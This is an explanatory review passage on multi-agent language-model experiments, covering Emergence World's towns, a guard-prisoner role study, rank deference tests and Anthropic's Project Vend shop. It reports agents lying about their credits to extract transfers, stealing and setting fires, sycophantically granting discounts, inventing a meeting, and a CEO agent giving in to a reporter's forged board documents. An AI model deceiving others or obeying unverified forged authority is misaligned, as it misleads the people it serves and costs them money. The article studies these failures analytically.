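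The announcement of *Emergence World* claims that agent societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually. The Grok town only weakly supports this. Tyl, using the company's chart of crimes, describes two quiet days and then a sudden spike. But when Emergence AI had a language model classify every logged action, including threats, failed attempts and mentions of crimes, it found 51 violations on the first date, 93 on the second and 100 on the third. Hostility was therefore common well before the supposed tipping point.

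The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and all died within seven days. Emergence AI attributes the deaths to a failure to take the actions needed for survival. The low crime was not a sign of cooperation, since the agents made two proposals but never voted on either, and declared only one relationship. Emergence AI labels this town "dysfunction", but its definition of that label requires the population to be intact, so "collapse" would fit better.

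The towns that died out had less time to write posts, pass laws or visit buildings, which partly explains their low totals. Comparing the two surviving towns avoids this problem, and they were quite similar on many measures. At least three agents used 73% of the non-criminal tools in the Claude town and 77% in the Gemini town. The Gini coefficient for credits, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one agent has everything), was 0.48 in the Claude town and 0.51 in the Gemini town. The large differences were in crime, lawmaking and dissent.

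### False pleas of poverty

Lying requires no special tool, so a crime counter can't detect it. Emergence AI therefore gave all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50, with instructions to flag deliberate falsehoods. Emergence AI then compared each flagged claim with the town's records. The most useful record was the credit ledger, which lists every transfer, theft and reward and when it happened. If an agent wrote that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, the ledger showed how many credits it had at that moment.

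| Town | Flagged | False plea of poverty | Other confirmed deception | Declared experiment | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town had 18 false pleas, the most of any town. Ignorance is unlikely to explain false pleas, since every agent's prompt stated its current balance. An agent might occasionally repeat an outdated figure, but the Grok agent Mira, for example, kept making false claims for too long for that to be the reason.

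The count of 18 is less striking than it sounds, though, because Emergence AI counted the same plea sent to five agents as five cases. All 29 flagged messages in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town's count was higher than the Grok town's mostly because its agents survived longer. Ten agents living for 15 days make 150 agent-days, so the Claude town had 18 / 150 = 0.12 false pleas per agent-day. The Grok town had at most about 40 agent-days, which gives at least about 4 / 40 = 0.10. The Claude town did have a higher rate of lies about credits than the Gemini town, which had 3 / 150 = 0.02.

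Other lies are harder to compare. Half of the flagged messages in the Gemini town made claims that no record could confirm or refute. The classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may also have been lenient towards agents running on a related model. It also flagged many true messages as lies. In one case, a Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and set a fire. The classifier flagged this as a fabrication, but the log showed it was true.

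The eleven "declared experiments" grew out of the town's own laws. The Claude agents had written testability into their constitution, and some announced experiments in which they would spread a false claim and measure how the others reacted. Anvil, for example, told Spark to publish one such claim as a blog or billboard post. Emergence AI left open whether such lies should count as violations.

None of the 29 messages came from the first nine dates in the log, so a one-week test of the Claude town would have found no deception. Emergence AI concludes from the five towns that a society's course is visible within the first week. This seems right for crime and survival, but not for deception.

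The audit also covered bribes and vote-buying, which agents proposed much more often than they carried out. The Grok agents offered to trade something for a vote about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, Emergence AI could confirm no completed bribes and only two completed vote trades, one of which the recipient later refunded.

### 237 or 352 crimes

The announcement of *Emergence World* gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, where three agents survived. The later research paper gives 237. Emergence AI doesn't explain the difference.

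The two figures may rely on different definitions of crime. The paper's crime indicator counts only successful punches, thefts and fires. The project's online repository for *Emergence World* also includes intimidation in that indicator, so the higher figure may contain threats. But the lower figure seems to contain at least one threat too, because it includes three violations by an agent called Kade, and the paper's description of that episode shows that one of them was a threat. The figures could also differ in whether they count failed attempts, or they could come from different runs. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers for the fires set by the mixed town's Flora, 28 in one place and 56 in another.

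The totals for the single-model towns come from the same announcement as the 352, so they may also be too high by the paper's definition. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure of 683 for the Gemini town. The exact numbers are much less certain than the order of the towns, which is probably right because a change of definition is unlikely to close gaps as large as those between 0, 2, 183 and 683.

Some accounts also mix up the towns. In the project's best-known story, two agents called Mira and Flora became a couple and set buildings on fire, and Mira later voted for its own deletion. Tyl places this in the Gemini town, while Verdict places it in the mixed town. All ten original agents in the Gemini town were alive at the end, so none of them can have been deleted. The mistake is easy to make because every town had a Mira and a Flora, and the pair in the mixed town ran on Gemini, which probably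 added to the confusion.

### Same roles, different societies

The roles did influence what agents talked about, but two agents with the same role could act on it very differently. Flora's role description called for taxes, penalties and an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. In the Claude town, Flora proposed the tax on inactivity and got it passed. In the Grok town, Flora brought up tax evaders while threatening Anchor, and stole Anchor's credits minutes later. Crime in the mixed town also followed an agent's model more closely than its role.

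This fits El Kandoussi's finding that copies of one model behave more alike in a group chat than different models do. All ten agents in a single-model town share the model's tendencies, so they may react similarly when someone wrongs them, even if they have distinct jobs and concerns. If the model tends to hit back when hit, so does nearly everyone in town, and a dispute between two residents can keep going. The same dispute would probably end in a town of agents that rarely retaliate.

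The study can't show how different the agents within a town became, because Emergence AI assigned the roles and personalities and its indicators describe whole towns. It didn't measure, for example, whether the ten Claude agents wrote or voted more differently from one another on day 15 than on day 1. The fifty-agent world of Alisch and colleagues is more informative on that question.

The differences between towns may also have causes other than the model. Emergence AI reports that it ran each configuration several times with generally consistent outcomes, but it published one representative run per town and didn't state how many others there were. By the reasoning of Zheng and colleagues, the four single-model towns count as four observations. The prompts also differed in one line, which named the model that powered the agent. An agent told that it is Grok may act on what the model has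 learned about Grok's reputation. Replacing the model's name with an invented one would be an easy way to test this. The temperature and context settings were each vendor's defaults, so they may have differed between towns too.

Emergence AI mostly used cheaper versions of the models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. The Grok model was a variant that doesn't reason before it answers, which could matter in a town where agents have to plan ahead to stay alive. The results therefore don't show how the four companies' models compare in general, and Emergence AI doesn't claim they do.

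Stronger models may behave differently. The repository for *Emergence World* announces a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, plus another mixed town. No results from it seem to be public as of early December 2026, and no independent replication of the first season is known. *The Energy Society* (2026) also studies whether agents cooperate when their survival is at stake, but its world is simpler, with a plain log of actions in place of the three kinds of memory. It therefore doesn't test whether the same towns would turn out the same way if rerun.

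## Guards and prisoners: what an assigned rank does

The residents of *Emergence World* had different roles but equal rank, since each had one vote. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025) gave two agents on the same model unequal rank by making one a prison guard and the other a prisoner. Guards used more hostile language than prisoners in nearly every setup, even when their prompts didn't describe them as cruel. The conversations were only 19 messages long, so they can't show how such a relationship develops over days. The study also had no pair of equals for comparison. A later experiment that included one suggests that copies of a model treat rank mainly as an instruction.

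### The mock prison

The setting comes from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had volunteers play guards and prisoners. Campedelli and colleagues wanted a situation with a clear difference in power. They did not aim to replicate the experiment or compare models with people.

The guard opened each conversation, and the two agents took turns until the guard had written ten messages and the prisoner nine. Every guard's goal was to keep control of the prison and avoid insubordination. The prisoner's goal was to get either an extra hour in the yard or permission to escape.

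Most prompts also described a personality. Abusive guards had instructions to be merciless and to humiliate the prisoner if needed, while respectful guards were to be humane and law-abiding. Prisoners were either peaceful or rebellious, though the rebellious ones were to rebel only if the guard seemed to ignore their needs. In the remaining conversations, both personalities were blank. This made five pairs of personalities. The researchers also varied whether the prompt mentioned their oversight and whether it warned that the conversation might become abusive:

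5 pairs × 2 goals × 2 oversight settings × 2 warning settings = 40 scenarios

Each model played every scenario ten times, for 400 conversations per model. The first version of the study, from 2024, covered five open models and 2,000 conversations. The later version added GPT-4.1, for a total of 2,400.

### Agents that wrote both parts

Many conversations failed because an agent spoke as the other one or wrote lines for both.

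| Model | Failed conversations |
|---|---|
| Command-r | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 | 13.3% |
| Orca 2 | 37.0% |
| Mixtral | 72.8% |
| Mistral | 90.5% |

In one Mixtral conversation, the guard invented a reply from the prisoner in its third message and began its fourth with a line that belonged to the prisoner. In a Mistral conversation, the guard used its first message to tell a whole story in which the prisoner cleaned his cell and the guard came back to inspect it. Its next message ended with the prisoner's release. The prisoner agent then wrote advice on how a prisoner should balance gratitude with firmness, followed by a sample dialogue.

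Two agents on one model can easily make mistakes like these, because the same weights can produce either character's lines and only the prompt indicates whose turn it is. Orca 2 and Mistral both have 7 billion weights, but Mistral failed more than twice as often, so size alone doesn't explain which models failed. The prisoner's goal made almost no difference to the failure rate.

Campedelli and colleagues dropped Mixtral and Mistral from the rest of the analysis. *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article from FBK, the Italian research institute where several of the researchers work, calls the other models far more robust. That overstates the robustness of Orca 2, which failed in more than a third of its conversations. GPT-4.1 mostly kept to its roles, so this kind of failure may be less of a problem for newer models, at least in short conversations.

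### Hostility came mostly from the guard

To measure hostility, the researchers ran every message through a program that classifies text as toxic or not. They then estimated how each personality changed the share of toxic messages in a conversation, compared with a blank personality. In the 2024 version, which analysed 993 conversations on three models, an abusive guard raised the share by 25.3 percentage points and a respectful guard lowered it by 12.4. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10.2 points and a peaceful one by 2.6.

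These separate figures are less solid than they look. Abusive and respectful guards never met a blank prisoner, so the data show only the combined effect of each pair. Adding 5 points to both guard figures and subtracting 5 from both prisoner figures would fit the data equally well. A peaceful prisoner would then seem to reduce hostility, so these figures don't support the researchers' suggestion that submissiveness may encourage abuse. The totals for each pair are more reliable:

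| Guard | Prisoner | Toxic messages, compared with the blank pair |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Rebellious | +36 points |
| Abusive | Peaceful | +28 points |
| Respectful | Rebellious | −2 points |
| Respectful | Peaceful | −10 points |

Campedelli and colleagues found that the guard's personality affected toxicity much more than the prisoner's did. Replacing a respectful guard with an abusive one raised the share of toxic messages by about 38 percentage points, while replacing a peaceful prisoner with a rebellious one raised it by only about 8. The experimenters assigned these personalities, though, rather than letting them develop.

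The blank pairs, which had no assigned personalities, are better evidence of what the roles do by themselves. The table implies that at least about a tenth of their messages were toxic, or roughly two per conversation. The share for respectful guards with peaceful prisoners was about 10 points lower, and it can't be less than zero. But the blank pairs still had reasons for conflict, because the guard had to prevent insubordination and the prisoner wanted something from the guard.

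The prisoner's goal had little effect on hostility. The share of toxic messages was 1.6 points lower in conversations about yard time than in those about escape, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A second program, which checked for harassment and violent language, gave similar results overall, although violent language was rarer.

When hostility was present throughout a conversation, it usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined. The researchers also tested whether one agent's hostility helped predict how hostile the other's next message would be, beyond what the second agent's previous message predicted. In every scenario, at least 75% of conversations showed no significant link, so they concluded that the agents were not reacting to each other's hostility.

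This is weak evidence against retaliation. With nine or ten messages from each agent, such a test would miss many real effects. Chance should produce a significant result in about 5% of conversations, so a rate as high as 25% in some scenarios might indicate a link. Agents on the same model do sometimes retaliate, as when Anchor punched Blackbox back in the Grok town.

### What the guards granted

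The guard could also agree to the prisoner's request, which is more of a decision than making a hostile remark. Two researchers read each conversation and judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. They disagreed in 19% to 32% of cases, depending on the model, and a third researcher decided those cases.

| Model | Granted yard time | Agreed to escape | Never asked to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65% | 3% | 91% |
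| Command-r | 51% | 5% | 68% |
| Orca 2 | 23% | 7% | 48% |

The last column gives the share of prisoners with the escape goal who never raised the subject. Among prisoners who made their request, the odds of success were 9.3 times higher for yard time than for escape. Compared with the blank pair, an abusive guard cut the odds by more than three quarters, whichever kind of prisoner it faced, while a respectful guard and a peaceful prisoner together tripled the odds. FBK reports larger effects for the GPT-4.1 version, where yard time was 35 times as likely to succeed as escape and abusive guards reduced the chances of success by 91%.

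The guard's personality therefore influenced its decisions as well as its tone, but the decisions had no consequences. A guard counted as persuaded if it promised to ask a supervisor about releasing the prisoner, even though the simulation had no supervisor and nobody could leave.

### Unequal rank or familiar characters

In the interview with FBK, Campedelli says that roles and hierarchy alone can trigger negative outcomes. The experiment can't separate the effect of role from the effect of hierarchy, because a guard has a different job and goal from a prisoner as well as more power. The model has also presumably learned from many stories about harsh guards. To isolate rank, the researchers would need to test two agents of equal standing in the same prison. They could also keep the difference in power and change the setting, for example to a librarian who decides whether a reader may borrow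 a rare book.

The models may also have been acting out the Stanford experiment itself, which their training data probably described. Half of the prompts mentioned it by name, and this made little difference to hostility. But the same passage told the agents that researchers could stop the experiment if the conversation became indecent, so the name could have encouraged hostility while the warning discouraged it. A model could also recognize the scene without being told the name.

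The toxicity scores measure the agents' words, so a convincing performance as a harsh guard would score high even if it harmed no one. In *Emergence World*, by contrast, an agent could steal another's credits and leave it unable to recharge. The prison study shows that an assigned role can bring out hostile language, but it doesn't show that a guard agent with real control over another agent would misuse that control.

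### A senior and a junior copy

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) includes the missing comparison between equals. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025, each read the same film review and rated how positive it was on a scale from 0 to 1. Barkett then used a prompt to introduce the copies to each other. In one condition, he described one copy as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee, and made clear whose judgment took precedence. In another, he gave both the same moderate rank. Each copy then saw its partner's rating and could revise its own.

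Barkett counted a copy as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01. The experiment also paired GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

| First agent | Second agent | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-4.1 nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
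| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Copies of equal rank deferred to each other about equally often. Making one copy senior and the other junior opened a gap of 35 points. The senior copy deferred 18 points less than an equal, and the junior copy 15 points more. Barkett's results list about 500 trials per condition, but the method description gives 50. A gap this large would be statistically significant with either number.

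The size of the gap depended heavily on how the prompt described rank. In a pilot study, Barkett described only the agents' credentials and expertise, and the gap was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. It became large once Barkett made one copy the leader and told both whose judgment should prevail. Barkett concludes that models treat authority mostly as a procedural instruction, whereas people defer to status even when it has nothing to do with the task. On this view, the junior copy deferred because it was following its prompt, much as the abusive guard was.

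Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh rank, since both agents deferred about three quarters of the time when GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo were paired as equals. A simpler explanation is that mixed pairs had more chances to defer. An agent can defer only if its partner gave a different rating, and two different models probably gave different ratings more often than two copies of one model did. This would also explain why the stronger model's deferral rate rose along with the weaker one's. If so, agents built on the same model may sometimes appear less deferential because they already agree.

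The effect of an assigned rank depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its rank. The newer GPT-4.1 nano deferred much less as a senior than as an equal, whichever model it was paired with. Models that follow instructions more closely may also follow an assigned rank more closely, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Rank in teams that do work

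Designers often assign ranks to agents so that they can work together. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems for writing software, have agents with titles such as chief technology officer and programmer. *Belief in Authority* (2026) points out that studies of such systems report better performance from these roles but rarely examine how an authoritative title may bias the other agents. Barkett's results suggest that a junior copy that has correctly found an error may defer to a senior copy that disagrees, even though their ranks reflect no difference in ability.

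It is harder to tell whether an AI manager improves a team's work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the direct evidence as contradictory. Studies often compare entire systems that also differ in their prompts, roles and tools, so any of these could explain the result. Its own experiment changes a manager's authority over a worker's output and keeps everything else fixed, including the models. The same question applies outside experiments, for example to the manager agent in Anthropic's Project Vend.

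Unequal power can also lead agents to do worse things than speak harshly. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) examines cooperation between agents with unequal power. In its case studies, some agents exploited their position and misrepresented information to others. The case studies do not show how often this happens.

The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 in the prison study and GPT-4.1 nano in Barkett's. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so these experiments can't show how current models respond to rank. The Minecraft colony that accepted Ada as its leader ran on a newer model, but nobody measured whether the other agents followed her when they had reason to think she was wrong.

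## Project Vend: a manager and a shopkeeper built on Claude

In Project Vend, a manager agent and a shopkeeper agent built on the same model worked together for months in a real shop, whereas Barkett's senior and junior copies only exchanged ratings of film reviews. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. The shop was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and its customers were employees, many of whom tried to trick the agents. Discounts fell sharply after the manager arrived, but the manager approved almost nine in ten of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers.

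### One agent and a small refrigerator

In the spring of 2025, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop alone. It decided what to stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, while Andon Labs employees filled the refrigerator.

Claudius lost money, largely because it tried to please its customers. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then resumed them within days. It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

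On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing notes about an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security staff had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The company warned that such episodes could have wider effects if many agents ran on similar models and went wrong for similar reasons.

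### A boss and a designer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Claudius also got two colleagues, Seymour Cash and Clothius.

| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Selling food and drinks, finding suppliers, dealing with customers | Customer database, inventory with purchase costs, web browser, payment links, reminders |
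| Seymour Cash | CEO: setting targets and approving financial decisions | A tool for setting objectives and measuring results |
| Clothius | Making custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise | Tools for putting images on products and ordering them |

Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches that handled different conversations. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explained in a 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Reality* that a single agent served customers badly when it had to jump between ten Slack conversations. The branches shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

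Petersson and Backlund added Cash because Claudius kept saying yes when people asked for free items. They wrote Cash a prompt that strongly emphasized profit. Cash could give Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents. In one message, Cash required its own approval for every financial decision, banned prices with a margin under 50%, and ended by telling Claudius to "Build the empire." Cash also wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 revenue target for the quarter, but the revenue figure in the message implies a gap of $12,350.80.

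Claudius organized a vote to name the CEO but mishandled it. It accepted one person's claim that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which added 164,000 votes. It later confused naming the CEO with electing one and announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job. The humans overseeing the project had to give the position to Cash.

### Approval for almost everything

Anthropic reports four changes after Cash's arrival:

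| Concession to customers | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | about 80% fewer |
| Free items | half as many |
| Refunds | three times as many |
| Store credits | twice as many |

Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many:

Share approved: 8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

Cash sometimes restrained Claudius by refusing its requests. The approval rate is harder to interpret because some requests were presumably reasonable, such as compensating someone for a late order, and Claudius may have stopped making the least defensible ones.

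The extra refunds and credits could have cancelled out the savings on discounts. In an invented example, a shop gives 100 discounts of $3 and ten refunds of $20 each month, at a total cost of $500. If discounts fall by 80% to 20 and refunds triple to 30, the cost rises to $660. Anthropic published only the relative changes, so the real balance is unknown. The shop was also growing, and more sales would have led to more refunds with or without Cash. Anthropic believes the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

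Backlund described how Cash became less strict as it talked with Claudius. At first Cash insisted on margins. Claudius would then say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would allow an exception. After enough messages, the two usually agreed.

Disobedience doesn't seem to have caused the shop's problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a deployment, probably this shop, where a CEO agent and two operations agents had worked together for months, and the company had not seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO. An agent that always obeys its manager can still get most of its requests approved if the manager is easy to persuade.

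### Transcendence, empires and onions

Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash declared "eternal transcendence" complete after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and credited the shop with $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and repeated the figures in its own list. Anthropic compares these conversations to the "spiritual bliss" pattern it had seen when testing Claude models.

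Andon Labs found that agents consistently wrote to each other in a wordier, less professional style than they used with customers. After a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, an operations agent wrote that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month with zero risk. The CEO agent, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, repeated both claims and called them an "empire transformation". It didn't ask where the $500 figure came from, although questioning such figures is an obvious part of a manager's job.

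This language could affect the work. Once, customers were asking for refunds that Andon Labs' staff had to process by hand, and the staff didn't respond for some time. The CEO agent described the delay as a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs reports that in extreme cases the sense of urgency stopped agents from using their tools efficiently. It saw no agent try to seize power in the way the agents' language might suggest.

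The onion contract began when an engineer asked Claudius about buying a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was enthusiastic and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly. If the market price was higher than $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, for example, the shop would owe $0.15 a pound, or $60. Neither agent objected until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologized.

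Many human managers wouldn't know about the onion law either. A more basic failure was that neither agent asked why a vending business should bet on the price of onions. Cash, the manager, wrote the terms itself, so here it took part in the mistake rather than overlooking it.

After hearing about thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A person again noticed the problem before Cash did. A second employee objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway.

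### Shared blind spots

Anthropic writes that Cash had many of the same deficiencies and blind spots as Claudius, and that this makes sense because they ran on the same model. In the company's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker suggests that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was "just too similar".

Suppose Claudius makes 20 bad decisions out of 100, and a manager misjudges one decision in five. The manager will miss about four of the 20 bad decisions if the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, but all 20 if they misjudge exactly the same cases.

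This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic reports no trial of a manager on a different model, and such a manager might have been just as lenient. By August 2025, Andon Labs had used six models in its vending machines and described all its agents as very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from training to be helpful. Other companies also train their models to be helpful, so changing the model might not remove the blind spot.

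The long conversations may have made things worse. Petersson hypothesizes that the two agents were still helpful assistants despite their prompts. He thinks they drifted back to that character as hours of their own messages filled the context and crowded out information from outside. If he is right, a manager on the same model might have been stricter had it seen only the cost and price of each order, without Claudius's arguments for an exception.

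Prompts also affected the agents' behavior. Anthropic eventually stopped most of the nightly rambling with more aggressive instructions, and better prompts reduced Claudius's unwise discounts. Andon Labs found that an agent became more careful when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded it of its profit goal. So the tendency to please customers was strong, but other text in the prompt could counteract it.

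### Why Clothius did better

Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, partly because Clothius had a clearly separate job, handling merchandise while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports, based on Anthropic's charts, that merchandise such as stress balls had margins above 40%. Hats with the shop's name on them lost about 50%, so Clothius also made pricing mistakes.

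Clothius designed T-shirts to customers' specifications and didn't have to correct another agent's judgment. It presumably ran on the same model as the others and was just as eager to please, but that eagerness does less harm when an agent is designing a T-shirt than when it has to refuse a discount. Two copies of a model with different tools and tasks can be useful to each other even if they would misjudge the same request in the same way.

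Clothius also had advantages unrelated to the division of work. Employees already wanted merchandise, and custom products are harder to compare with cheaper ones elsewhere. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself. Some of the success that might be attributed to the new agent was probably due to the machine.

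### What made the shop profitable

The shop made steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's chart. Cash's message about its third-quarter target shows that it was at work by September. Andon Labs reported on August 28 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. Cash's arrival therefore wasn't enough by itself to make the shop steadily profitable, though its effects could have taken time to appear.

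Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, just before the steady profits began. The new model may have helped, but Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius switched to it, and the company kept changing other things throughout the project.

Better tools are a more direct explanation for some of the improvement. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, which made selling at a loss less likely. It could also compare suppliers in a browser and collect payment before placing an order.

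Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Before answering a product request, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time instead of making a quick guess. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. A procedure like this gives the model new information before it decides, whereas a second agent may repeat the first one's guess.

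Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals after months of testing it, which would have reduced discounts even without a CEO. Anthropic made no controlled comparison, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed to the profit. Anthropic could have measured Cash's effect by running the shop with and without the CEO in alternate weeks, while keeping the model, tools and prompts fixed. A third set of weeks with a CEO built on another company's model would have tested the explanation based on shared blind spots.

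### Forged documents in a newsroom

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. Wilkins reports in the Futurism article *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000 and orders to make a profit, and that it initially refused to buy a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Claudius's resistance weakened once about 70 journalists could write to it. After 140 messages, the investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded it to give everything away for two hours as an economic experiment. Another journalist convinced it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and prices fell to zero. Claudius then ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had earlier refused to buy.

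Cash then stopped the free promotion. This is the clearest reported case of the manager reversing a bad decision by the shopkeeper, and it suggests that two agents on the same model don't always make the same mistake. Cash may have judged the promotion differently because it had a different prompt and had not taken part in Long's 140-message exchange with Claudius.

Long responded with forged documents that appeared to show the company's board had suspended Cash's decision-making power and all for-profit sales. Cash resisted at first but then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The trial ended after three weeks with the shop about $1,000 in debt.

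Cash could restrain Claudius but could not reliably verify claims that someone above it had changed the rules. This fits Barkett's suggestion that models treat authority largely as an instruction about whose decision prevails. A second agent offers little protection against forged instructions if it cannot check them independently. Requiring confirmation from a known person through a separate channel would address this more directly than giving the CEO a stricter personality.

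### Later shops and a marketplace

By the time of their 2026 interview, Petersson and Backlund were running Cash and Claudius on a newer Sonnet model, and the two agents had divided the work more clearly. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box for sale, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Claudius had also become better at quoting sensible prices, so it had less need for a strict boss.

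The clearer division of roles didn't prevent a quarrel. While the agents were organizing a purchase, Cash told Claudius to step away and let it place the order. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message in time. When it cheerfully reported that it had bought the item, Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. Both agents were trying to buy the same item, so the dispute came from poor coordination, much like the missing pickaxe in Altera's Minecraft example.

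Andon Labs has since opened full shops and cafés. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent that acts as CEO and other agents that handle procurement, customer communications and logistics. The lead agent at one café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. It is unclear whether all the agents in a business run on the same model, so these businesses don't yet show whether a manager should run on a different model from the agents it manages.

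Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested many same-model agents with competing interests. In December 2025, 69 employees each had a Claude agent buy and sell personal belongings for them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, twice with every agent on Claude Opus 4.5 and twice with a mix of Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention.

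The agents' prompts included their owners' wishes about negotiation. One owner asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the act while haggling over a used bicycle. It offered $55 against an asking price of $75, and the two agents settled on $65. Other owners asked for tough bargaining, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices.

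As with Cash, a persona could change an agent's manner much more than its results. But the buyers and sellers in Anthropic's market were colleagues, so agents had less reason to bargain hard than they might elsewhere. The choice of model had a clearer effect. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both ran on Opus.

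## Persistent agents in working use: chat communities and coding teams

In Anthropic's shop, Andon Labs and Anthropic decided which agent would be the manager and which would design T-shirts. Agents that run for weeks outside a game without assigned jobs are rarer. The six agents in OpenLife took up different activities and held different positions in their group, but they ran on four models. Long-running coding teams are closer to same-model groups, but people assigned most of their roles. Cursor, which makes a code editor, introduced roles after agents of equal rank avoided the hard tasks.

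### Six agents on a Discord server

Masumori and colleagues started the first OpenLife agent on March 27, 2026, and added the others later. The agents and people shared a server on Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could also use the internet, publish their work and spend money. None had an assigned task. Each call to the model used part of a budget that began at $600, and an agent that ran out would stop for good. No agent earned enough to keep going, so from May 9 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

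| Agent | Model | Reported work or position |
|---|---|---|
| sami | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Essays, a blog and a small game; others addressed it most |
| uro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More than 1,000 pieces of music |
| liv | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Animations made of text characters; addressed others most |
| ne | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A social media account |
| me | GPT-5.4 | A social media account |
| nyx | Gemma 4 26B | On the edge of the group |

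Unlike the agents in Smallville, these agents seem to have started without written characters. OpenLife extends OpenClaw, an agent platform whose default prompt described a personal assistant with no independent goals. In *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026), the first agent describes starting as a blank process without a name. On the third day it named itself after a Japanese word for waking and wrote its own identity file.

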